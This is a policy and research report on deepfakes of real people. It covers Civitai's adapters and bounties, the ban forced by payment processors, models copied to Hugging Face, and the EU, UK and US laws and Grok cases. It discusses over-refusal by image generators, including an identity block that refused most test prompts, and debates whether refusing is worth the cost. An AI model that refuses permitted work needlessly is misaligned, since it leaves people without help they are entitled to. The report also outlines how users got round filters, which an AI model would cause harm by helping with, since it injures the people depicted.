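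Maiberg (2025) explains in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that Civitai hosted adapters for particular sex acts as well as adapters for real people. Users could not publish sexual pictures of real people on the site, but they easily got around this by downloading both kinds of adapter and combining them at home. After an earlier investigation by 404 Media, Civitai had blocked prompts that paired celebrities' names with sexual terms, but only in its own site's generator, so the block didn't affect anyone who had downloaded the files.

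Civitai did judge models by their purpose when children were involved. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The company also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual images of children. Uploaders may have disguised other such models, but the blocked attempts show that a sharing site can check what a model is for.

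Hugging Face had a stricter written rule. Hawkins and colleagues quote its policy against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented". In December 2024 they still found 197 Stable Diffusion and Flux models of real people there, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent. They suspect that the company mostly waits for someone to report a model before acting.

Seven months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that the site's rules banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues, who describe the rules differently, cite a 2023 version of the policy, so Hugging Face may have changed the wording in between. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions.

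### Paying for a likeness

In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users request a model or picture and offer Buzz, the site's virtual currency, as a reward. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, and at least one was for a private person with no significant online presence.

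*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About three in five asked for an adapter, which the buyer could reuse. The researchers used a language model to find requests involving real people and confirmed 323 by hand, of which 289 involved women and 31 involved men.

Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. The number of buyers with sexual purposes is probably higher, since a buyer could ask for an ordinary likeness and add the nudity themselves. The researchers may also have missed some sexual requests. The language model would not process very explicit pictures, so they gave it only the title and description of requests that Civitai had rated as explicit.

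Real people accounted for 7% of the requests, less than half their share of published adapters. One likely reason is that users didn't need to pay for an adapter of a famous actress if a free one already existed. Across all subjects, the average payment was $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for others, excluding any payments that users arranged privately.

Demand came from more than a few obsessive users. The most active fifth of those who requested real people posted 56% of these requests, compared with 53% for non-explicit requests of all kinds. Ghosh and colleagues also calculated Gini coefficients, which run from 0 if everyone posts equally to 1 if one person posts everything. The coefficient for requests for real people was 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.41 for non-explicit requests.

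The supply of celebrity models was more concentrated than the demand. In Hawkins and colleagues' count, about half of the accounts that had uploaded celebrity models had uploaded only one. The other half, about 1,400 accounts, had uploaded 96% of the total, and one of them had uploaded 975. Civitai could therefore have removed nearly all the celebrity models by acting against those 1,400 accounts, but if it had banned the most active requesters, much of the demand would have remained.

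Civitai applied its own rules unevenly. On some requests involving real people, it displayed a notice that only work-safe images were allowed, with instructions for how the person could have the request removed. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%). Even with so few sexual requests, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Civitai prohibited requests for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued. Three buyers said they wanted pictures of themselves. A fourth said, after other users objected, that the woman in his sample pictures was his wife. Civitai had no procedure for confirming these claims, and the woman had no way to confirm that she had consented.

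### How payment companies forced a ban

Civitai gave up models of real people only when its income was at risk. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped people earning money from the likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May, after which users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships.

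On 22 May the company announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and mentions new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban covered private people as well as celebrities, and innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. It also covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

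Journalists had been reporting on Civitai's part in sexual deepfakes since 2023, and its rules had changed several times without ending the supply of adapters. The threat to its card payments ended that supply within weeks. Many users moved their models to a competitor, Tensor.Art, but by July that site was also restricting sexual and celebrity models because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

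Payment companies are a crude means of protecting people, however. They can force a site to change its rules without any court or legislature deciding that the material is unlawful. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure on the games store Itch.io and raises concerns about artists whose work harms nobody. Civitai's safest way to satisfy a processor was to ban all real people's likenesses, so it removed adapters of Vladimir Putin along with those of actresses. The company said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow it to bring back adapters of people who agree. This pressure also doesn't work on sites that take no card payments.

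### Where the models went

Before the ban, when Civitai first announced that it was under pressure, some users organised a project on the chat service Discord to archive models. By July 2025, 404 Media had used a list from Wagner and Cetinic to find more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. This was about a tenth of the models of real people that Civitai had deleted, which numbered at least 50,000.

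A search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not have found these copies, because uploaders gave them names such as "Test model". Users had to look up the original model on a separate archive site and follow a link to the copy.

The ban's overall effect is harder to measure because nobody counted the same thing in the same way before and after it. The best later count is by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They used 99 keywords to search eight sharing sites for models that openly advertised uses the sites' own rules restricted. They found 23,947 such models, of which only 935 offered the likeness of a real person. The table compares that result with the earlier counts by Hawkins and colleagues and by 404 Media.

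| Date | Where | What the researchers or journalists counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Civitai | Models tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| December 2024 | Hugging Face | Stable Diffusion and Flux models of real people | 197 |
| July 2025 | Hugging Face | Copies of real-person models deleted from Civitai | over 5,000 |
| May 2026 | Eight sites | Models openly advertising a real person's likeness | 935 |

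The 97% drop between the first and last rows suggests that far fewer people now advertise these models openly, but it doesn't show that 97% of the models disappeared. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag, whereas Wang and colleagues could find only models that matched their keywords. They would have missed a model called "Test model", and uploaders have had more reason to use such names since the ban.

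The increase on Hugging Face is more certain. The December count of 197 was too low because it left out rarely used models and any with uninformative names. But users made the 5,000 copies of Civitai material as part of a known archiving effort, so some of it clearly moved to Hugging Face.

Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration in April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. In their collection, 62% of the restricted models from that month were on an archive site, and most of those had arrived from Civitai on a single day. "Migration" may be the wrong word, because the archive collects models from other sites, and a copy there doesn't mean the uploader left Civitai. The number of new restricted models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These figures cover all kinds of restricted models, and only about 4% of the models in the whole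 study offered a real person's likeness, so the figures are weak evidence about those models.

Two estimates of how many archived models had been deleted from their original site differ widely, and much of the difference comes from which models were sampled. Wang and colleagues found that Civitai had banned 12% of the restricted models on the archive. Most of the models in their sample had nothing to do with real people, and Civitai still allowed many of them. Cui and colleagues followed links from a forum where users request sexual fakes, and found that 63% of the sexual models on an archive site had disappeared from their original site at least once. About 60% of the sexual models on the forum were adapters of particular people, which Civitai no longer allows.

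*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied 282,154 comments from a community on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Mentions of adapters, models and related tools rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that sharing had moved there from Civitai. But their data begin after the ban, so they can't show how common such mentions were before it.

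### What removal achieves when copies persist

The ban did hinder some people. In July one forum user complained that people now had to make celebrity adapters privately and that he couldn't find any for two women. Maiberg reports that a prolific maker of sexual fakes told a Telegram group the removals had really affected him. A member of the archiving project said that many thousands of models could not be saved. These are only a few people, but they opposed the ban and had no reason to exaggerate its success.

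Users who lacked the right adapter could not count on others for help. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for fakes in the comments they studied, and found a shared picture or file in reply to only 62. Their software missed some replies, so the true number is higher. Some users learned to make the pictures themselves. Of 71 named users who started posting fakes during the study, 40 had previously been in contact with someone who shared tools or instructions.

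Users copied only about a tenth of the deleted models, which makes the ban look more effective than it was. People presumably saved the most popular models first. On Civitai, the top 100 celebrity models made up 0.3% of the total but received almost 10% of the downloads, so the copied tenth could meet much more than a tenth of the demand. The ban probably helped lesser-known women most, because few people had thought to save models of them.

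Hugging Face could make the remaining copies harder to keep online by recognising them from their hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint that stays the same if someone renames the file. Civitai identifies each model by its hash, and Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share the hashes of models they have banned. An uploader could avoid a match by changing each file slightly, but that would mean extra work for anyone copying thousands of them.

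The copying is also the work of relatively few people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 424 Hugging Face accounts. Most of the collections containing these files had no description, so other users have little to report. A company could find many of the files by checking hashes or investigating the busiest accounts, but it will miss them if it waits for complaints.

Even if the sites removed every adapter of a real person, this would do little for a private person whose classmate or former partner trains one at home and never publishes it. In November 2025 one forum user said he had followed a guide to make adapters of every girl he knew. Even if he uploaded them to Civitai, the site's automated checks would have trouble recognising people who aren't famous.

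Adapters of particular people are also becoming less necessary, since newer models can copy a face from a single photograph. Someone who wants to make a sexual fake this way may still need an adapter that lets the model depict nudity or a sex act, and Civitai's ban on real people doesn't cover such adapters. Wagner and Cetinic's January 2025 list of the site's 30 most popular adapters included one with "Nudify" in its name and more than 363,000 downloads.

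## What the law requires of developers, services and users

Civitai removed its adapters of real people because payment companies insisted; no court had ordered it to. The European Union has since begun to regulate the tools themselves, with a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Most other laws apply only when someone creates, posts or hosts a picture, and most of the new ones cover only sexual pictures.

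### The European ban on nudification systems

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps is part of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, along with a ban on systems that make sexual images of children. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, nobody may now place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it in the EU.

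The new clause covers any AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The consent has to be for that particular image, so a model who posed nude for a photographer has not agreed to AI pictures of her.

By itself, this clause would cover nearly every capable image generator, because a determined user can get a forbidden picture out of most of them. A second paragraph therefore narrows it. A provider (whoever supplies the system) breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such pictures, as with a nudifier app. A provider of a general image generator breaks it only if both forbidden pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks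 reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent those pictures and correct misuse.

Whether a deployer (anyone who uses the system) breaks the rule depends on their purpose. Someone who uses a generator with weak safeguards to illustrate a furniture catalogue does nothing illegal, even if it accidentally produces an indecent picture.

The recitals, explanatory notes that help courts interpret an EU law, define the banned pictures in more detail. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The person's face and body must look realistic, but the setting need not, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of an actress on the Moon but not a cartoon of her. Changing the background of an existing nude photograph is allowed, but exposing more of the body is not. An app designed to make nude pictures can stay on the market if it can reliably collect and prove the consent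 of the person depicted.

The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a provider could comply with it and still let users generate pictures of real people in swimwear without their consent. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok in January fall outside the ban for this reason.

### Whether the ban reaches published weights

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. A bare file of weights may therefore fall outside the ban. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) concludes that it isn't obvious whether the ban covers distributing weights.

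The ban probably covers at least some open-weight releases. Alexandersson notes that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to prohibited systems. The recitals also mention open-source releases when they discuss which corrections a provider can reasonably make, which would make little sense if no such release could break the ban. Many developers also publish a program for running the weights or offer the same model on their own servers, and a hosted generator is plainly a system.

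If a release counts as a system, whether it passes the test depends on its safeguards. The first Stable Diffusion would probably fail if Stability AI released it today, because switching off its filter would not count as a significant technical modification.

A developer that has filtered its data and retrained its model is in a much stronger position to show that its safeguards are adequate. The European Parliament and Council list data cleaning and refusal training among the suitable measures, and the effects of both stay in the weights after download. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent forbidden pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely, so they don't have to prevent every one. Black Forest Labs' tests of FLUX.2 could help establish what the state of the art is. Developers that report no retraining or testing, like most of those Kamachee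 and colleagues reviewed, would find it harder to demonstrate that their safeguards are adequate.

Adapters are the hardest case. A filtered model may draw nudity badly until a user loads an adapter someone else published, and the Regulation doesn't settle whether loading one is a significant technical modification. If it is, the model's developer is not responsible for the result. If it isn't, developers would have to build models that resist other people's adapters, which few methods claim to do. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027.

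Alexandersson argues that someone who makes an adapter for undressing people in images becomes the provider of a prohibited system, and that uploading it is illegal. This reading is reasonable when a business sells the adapter, but less certain for a hobbyist, because the Act defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. An adapter alone also might not count as a system.

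In April, before lawmakers agreed the final text, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban could go further than intended for open-source AI. It wanted liability only for providers that neither adopt adequate safeguards nor act against misuse. The final test is close to that proposal. Lawmakers also accepted that a correction must be reasonable given how a provider released its system, so the ban doesn't seem to require providers to recall weights from private disks, which would be impossible.

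### Penalties and the first days of enforcement

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a nudifier company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. The lower cap makes sense for a start-up that misjudged its filters, but it seems low for a small company whose whole business is illegal.

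National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for systems built into the largest online platforms, which should include Grok on X. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, published before the ban became law, one national regulator said the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level".

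On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short a time to judge the ban, but the operators most likely to ignore it may also be hard to find or fine. The Commission has started with companies it can reach. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop the spread of nudifier apps.

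In January 2026 the British government said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to make it a criminal offence to create or supply tools designed to produce non-consensual intimate images. An offence limited to tools designed for that purpose would cover a nudifier app but not a general model such as FLUX.2, however easily people could misuse it. The EU's second test goes further by covering general generators without adequate safeguards.

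### Marks and labels

The AI Act also imposes two duties that cover clothed pictures. Providers must mark their generators' output in a machine-readable format, as OpenAI does with signed metadata and watermarks. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, in a way people can notice.

The duty to label deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The marking duty began the same day for new systems, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Breaking either rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

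The Commission has published optional icons for the labels, one for fully generated material and another for human work altered with AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up*). Makers of clearly artistic or satirical works must still disclose AI material, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits.

Open-source systems are not exempt from these duties, but home users largely are. The Act does not treat someone as a deployer if they use AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so a campaign consultant must label a deepfake made for a client, but someone who makes one for fun need not. This definition, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, casts doubt on Alexandersson's claim that making a fake nude on a home computer directly breaches the AI Act. A regulator might argue that abusing another person is not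 a purely personal activity, but national criminal law is a firmer basis for prosecuting a private user.

### What platforms must remove

The United States regulates the hosting of these pictures more than the software that makes them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to let people report intimate images, real or AI-made, that were published without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

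A valid request must include a signature, enough information to find the picture, a statement that the person depicted did not consent, and contact details. The victim doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake. This is a considerable advantage for someone like Taylor, whose manager believed the images of her were real. But a new fake made from the same photograph is not an identical copy, so she would have to report it separately.

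The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith but, unlike American copyright law, gives users no procedure to contest a removal. A cautious platform therefore has a reason to delete a reported picture before checking it, even if the picture is legal and was falsely reported by someone who dislikes it. The duty also doesn't cover adapters, because they are files of weights, not images. If Civitai received a valid request about a sample picture, it would have to remove the picture but could leave the model used to make it online.

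The main platform laws in the EU and Britain impose broader duties but set no comparable deadline. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that learns of illegal content must act promptly or risk liability, and the largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to society. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to protect users from illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

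### The investigations and lawsuits over Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, became an early test of these laws because it both made the pictures and published them on X. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one under the DSA two weeks later. iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* calls the episode a crucial opportunity to test existing European rules. It says authorities also opened investigations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which treats a recognisable picture of a person as personal data.

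In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued the company over sexualised pictures of her. The lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon announced in late November are still at an early stage. X restricted Grok in January, before any regulator could have finished an investigation.

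The American cases may depend on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for information that somebody else provides, such as users' posts. If a user uploads a fake nude, X can invoke this protection. If Grok generates the picture, a plaintiff can argue that the company helped create it and did not merely host it. The company can answer that Grok only carried out a user's instruction. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument, since Grok produced nearly everything visible in the new parts of the picture from a single sentence.

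### Offences for people who make or share sexual fakes

In England and Wales it has been an offence since January 2024 to share an intimate image without the consent of the person depicted, even if the image is fake. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if nobody shares it, or to ask someone else to create one. The law treats images of a person wearing only underwear as intimate, so it covers some pictures that the EU ban does not.

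The creation offence also covers making images with open-weight models on private computers, but it is hardest to detect there. If the maker never shares a fake, the police would usually find it only while searching a device during another investigation.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of a real person, or to threaten to, but not to create one. The maximum prison sentence for publishing is two years if the picture shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. For adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern.

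The fake must also be indistinguishable from a genuine picture to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. This requirement keeps the law from covering crude drawings and obvious jokes, but it could also exclude some harmful fakes. A man who writes "AI" across a realistic nude of his former partner might argue that nobody could mistake it for a photograph, though the label would hardly lessen the humiliation.

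Two American bills would let people sue over fake images of themselves. Under the DEFIANCE Act, victims of sexual deepfakes could claim fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 in the most serious cases, from those who make or share them. It passed the Senate without objection in January 2026 and then needed a House vote. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, with exceptions for news, commentary and parody. It would cover clothed pictures, as well as products designed mainly to copy particular people without permission. Those products could include an adapter made to depict one actress, but would not include a general image model.

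Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to copyright law. People could demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of them published without their consent, and could seek compensation. The protection would last until 50 years after death and would generally not apply to satire and parody. It would cover only making an imitation available to the public, so keeping a picture on a home computer would not infringe it.

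### Why a judge rejected California's election laws

California passed two laws against election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2839 banned people from distributing, with malice, materially deceptive pictures, video or audio of candidates in the months around an election, and it required a label on parodies. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws in court, and X later joined the case.

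Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck the law down in August 2025. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is false. A law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more than necessary. Mendez accepted that fair elections are such a purpose, but found that the law restricted more speech than necessary because it also covered satire and criticism that defamed nobody.

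The required label was part of the problem because it had to be as large as the largest other text in a video, and on Kohls's advertisement it would have filled the screen. Mendez considered rebuttals by candidates and journalists a less restrictive remedy. That reasoning is stronger for a presidential candidate, whose denials receive wide coverage, than for a school board candidate who learns of a forged photograph the night before the vote.

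The judge rejected AB 2655 under Section 230 instead, because that federal statute bars states from holding platforms responsible for their users' posts in this way. He therefore did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. Neither ruling binds courts in other states, but the same constitution and federal statute apply there. A narrower law, such as one against false pictures of polling stations that mislead people about how to vote, would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

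Sexual deepfakes are easier to regulate because they harm the person depicted whether or not viewers believe the picture, and they seldom contribute to public debate. Legislators can also define nudity more precisely than deception. The TAKE IT DOWN Act still restricts speech, and it gives people whose posts are removed no way to appeal, which is probably its weakest point in a constitutional challenge.

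### A false picture of a politician

Suppose a man uses an open-weight model on his own computer to make a realistic picture of a mayoral candidate accepting an envelope of cash. The candidate is clothed in the picture, and the meeting never happened. The table shows how some of the main laws apply.

| | European Union | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker who keeps it private | Outside the nudification ban; no duty to label | Outside the intimate-image offences | Outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
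| Person who posts it | National law on defamation and image rights; must label it if made professionally | Defamation; possible election offence | Defamation; election laws in some states |
| Platform | Must act on notices of illegal content; extra duties for the largest platforms | Must deal with illegal content | Largely immune under Section 230 |
| Developer | Must mark output if it supplies a system | Outside the proposed nudification offence | Outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act |

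A person who makes an image but doesn't share it faces little legal risk. Defamation requires communicating the image to someone else, and the GDPR exempts purely household activities.

Once a user posts a fake image of a candidate involved in bribery, the candidate can sue him for defamation, because the image amounts to an accusation. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This is normally difficult, but a user who invented the scene can hardly say he thought it was real. Someone else who reposts the image in good faith has a much better defence. In Britain, it is also an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election, although a court would have to accept that an image without words makes such a statement.

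If a campaign employee made the picture for work, the EU's labelling duty would apply. A volunteer who made it in their free time might be exempt, even if it reached just as many voters. Someone who only reposts another person's deepfake is not a deployer either, because they have not used the AI system.

The platform's duties depend on whether the picture is illegal. A European platform that receives a complaint has to judge whether the picture defames the candidate, often without knowing what happened. The largest platforms there must also address risks to elections from lawful material. The European Commission seeks views on how they should handle generative AI and manipulated information in its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects a platform that leaves the picture up, and the 48-hour rule doesn't apply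 because the candidate is clothed.

These laws are hardest to apply to the developer. The EU ban doesn't apply, since the picture shows no intimate parts, and none of the other laws in the table requires a model to block such a scene. Only the marking duty clearly applies to the generator. A developer can meet it by supplying software that adds a watermark, but the person making the picture can run the same weights in a program that adds none.

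## The case for allowing and the case for forbidding realistic images of real people

Most new laws cover only sexual images, so companies and developers still decide for themselves whether their generators may make other realistic images of real people. Supporters of looser rules mainly cite free expression, while supporters of stricter rules mainly cite consent.

### The argument for allowing

Satire, history and political comment are about particular people, so they need those people's faces. A joke about a president's vanity doesn't work if the picture shows an invented leader. Few critics dispute this, but some doubt that the picture has to look like a photograph. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asks the company to treat traditional fine art of public figures more leniently than photorealistic pictures, because art is less likely to deceive. Such a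 rule would allow most satire, since cartoonists have always worked without photorealism, but it would still block a parody of an official portrait, which is funny only if it looks like one.

A drawn style doesn't prevent every harm either. In spring 2025 the White House published a picture of an official detaining a crying woman, supposedly an illegal immigrant. According to UTS, it imitated the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Such a picture can humiliate the person it shows even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

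Joanne Jang led work on model behaviour at OpenAI when it dropped its block on images of public figures in March 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, she argues that employees of AI companies should not be "the arbiters" of what people may create. She writes that after every launch, staff discover uses they had never imagined, so a ban written in advance forbids things the people who wrote it didn't consider. Refusals can also insult people. OpenAI's model used to refuse requests to make someone in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied there was something offensive about those features.

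But a company that stops deciding who is important still has to decide which scenes are harmful. OpenAI's opt-out form is for public figures, so someone there presumably still has to judge whether an applicant is one. Only a company with no rules avoids these decisions, and Jang doesn't propose that. She wants stricter protection for under-18s, for example, so her argument supports narrow rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that competition from xAI and political pressure against moderation also played a part. Those motives may explain the timing, but they don't make her reasoning wrong.

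Jang also thinks companies undercount everyday benefits. She describes colleagues asking whether better memes were worth having if people could use them to hurt someone. In her view, asking this means having to justify many small pleasures against a hypothetical worst case. The benefits lost by refusing are also hard to see, because nobody reports a joke or history lesson that was never made. This is a strong objection to DALL·E 3's identity block, which refused nearly two-thirds of the prompts in one of OpenAI's tests.

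It is a much weaker objection to a ban on particular scenes. The user enjoys the picture while the person in it is harmed, and many small pleasures for some people probably cannot make up for a serious injury to another. A company can usually avoid weighing the two, because a ban on sexual pictures of real people blocks almost no memes.

### The argument for forbidding

The argument from consent starts from a distinction that *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) draws between harm to viewers, who may believe something false, and harm to the person depicted, whose likeness someone has used without permission. Either can occur without the other. A label on a fake nude stops viewers from being fooled but doesn't protect the woman depicted, and forums for sexual deepfakes routinely label their pictures as fake. Pictures that aren't nude can also harm the person depicted, as when some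 people have used AI to remove women's hijabs.

Many young people seem to accept this reasoning. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the child-protection group Thorn, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 84% said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Of those who saw harm, 31% cited emotional effects and 30% cited damage to reputation, while fewer (25%) cited viewers' inability to recognise the fake. Some disagreed, including a 16-year-old who said the panic disappears once everyone knows the picture is fake.

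However, a general rule of "no picture without consent" forbids too much. Politicians don't consent to caricatures, unflattering news photographs or novels about their time in office. If their refusal were enough, they could veto any picture that mocked them, and American courts have strongly protected this kind of political speech. Qiwei and colleagues make their case about sexual images, where it is most convincing. Banning a clothed picture needs further justification, such as a false accusation, a commercial use or a subject who has no public role.

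Critics of opt-outs add that silence doesn't count as agreement, because many people don't know they can object. Jang describes OpenAI's opt-out list as open to anyone its models can depict, and one reader of her essay asked what this meant for "normal" figures. By that description, the list should be open to everyone, since the generator can edit any uploaded photograph.

To recognise everyone on an opt-out list that long, the company would have to store measurements of their faces and compare every uploaded face with all of them. If a million people registered, and the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, each uploaded face would produce one false match on average. An opt-out is therefore workable for a few thousand celebrities but not for the public.

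The last argument for forbidding realistic fakes is that they lose their context when people share them. When someone reposts only the picture, new viewers don't see the caption or the name of the joke account, and they lack its followers' expectations. Defenders of satire can reply that people also quote words out of context, and that nobody would ban a joke for that reason. The risk depends on the scene. A picture of a president rowing a bathtub across the Atlantic is still obviously a joke after many reposts, but viewers could mistake a picture of him in handcuffs for a real photograph.

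### Whether limits are pointless while open-weight models exist

Some people think the debate about hosted services is beside the point. The blog Educated Guesswork argues that companies can't practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can switch to open models, so policy has to focus on the effects of misuse. Kamachee and colleagues discuss a broader "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's restrictions achieve nothing if another has already released a model without them. This argument assumes that open-weight models can make the forbidden images, which is largely true. It also assumes that people will switch to those models when a hosted service refuses their requests, which depends on the person.

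Determined users often turn to open-weight models. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that people who make sexual images of children prefer these models because they run offline and leave little opportunity for detection.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most careful study of whether people move elsewhere. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later the site Mr. Deepfakes closed after losing a key service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened to each site's deepfake section without the two events, they used a weighted average of sections devoted to other pornography, chosen so that it closely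 tracked the deepfake section before the events.

Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. A large forum gained 737 posts a week, the "AI-generated" section of an image site gained 103, and 4chan's board for sexual requests gained 3,294. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes.

But the increase may have other causes. The comparison sections contained ordinary pornography, so better AI tools would have produced the same gap. The forum's increase began in March, before either event, while the image site's sharpest increase came after mid-June. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days shortly before the House vote. The Act's removal duty didn't apply until May 2026, so the study measured reactions to a coming law rather than to enforcement. The study gives good reason to doubt that closing one site stops people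 who already belong to these communities, but it didn't test limits on hosted generators.

The evidence about casual users comes mainly from Grok. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), about half of the sampled pictures from Grok's account on X around New Year showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%. X announced its block on revealing edits only on 14 January, so the fall probably began before the announcement. X may have added filters early. It had also limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers, who may have requested different images.

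The earlier surge is better evidence against the futility argument than the later fall, because some users may have moved to Grok's own website and app, which could still produce full nudity. Open-weight models had been available for more than three years when X put an editing button on other people's photographs, yet users made millions of sexualised pictures within days. This suggests that easy access to a hosted tool increased the number of such pictures.

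Other evidence suggests that casual users choose whichever tool is easiest to find. In Thorn's survey, 24 people said they had made deepfake nudes of someone else. Of these, 70% had downloaded the app from their device's app store, and 71% had learned about such tools through social media. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with a report by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog. Roughly 40% of the apps its searches found in Apple's and Google's stores could show women nude or scantily clad, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

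How much a limit achieves also depends on whether one counts pictures or victims. In an invented example, 900 casual users each make two fakes of one person they know, and 100 determined users each make 50, for a total of 6,800 pictures. If a refusal leads 720 of the casual users to give up, the number of pictures falls by only 21%, but 720 people are spared. A limit could therefore protect many people even if the total on a forum changes little.

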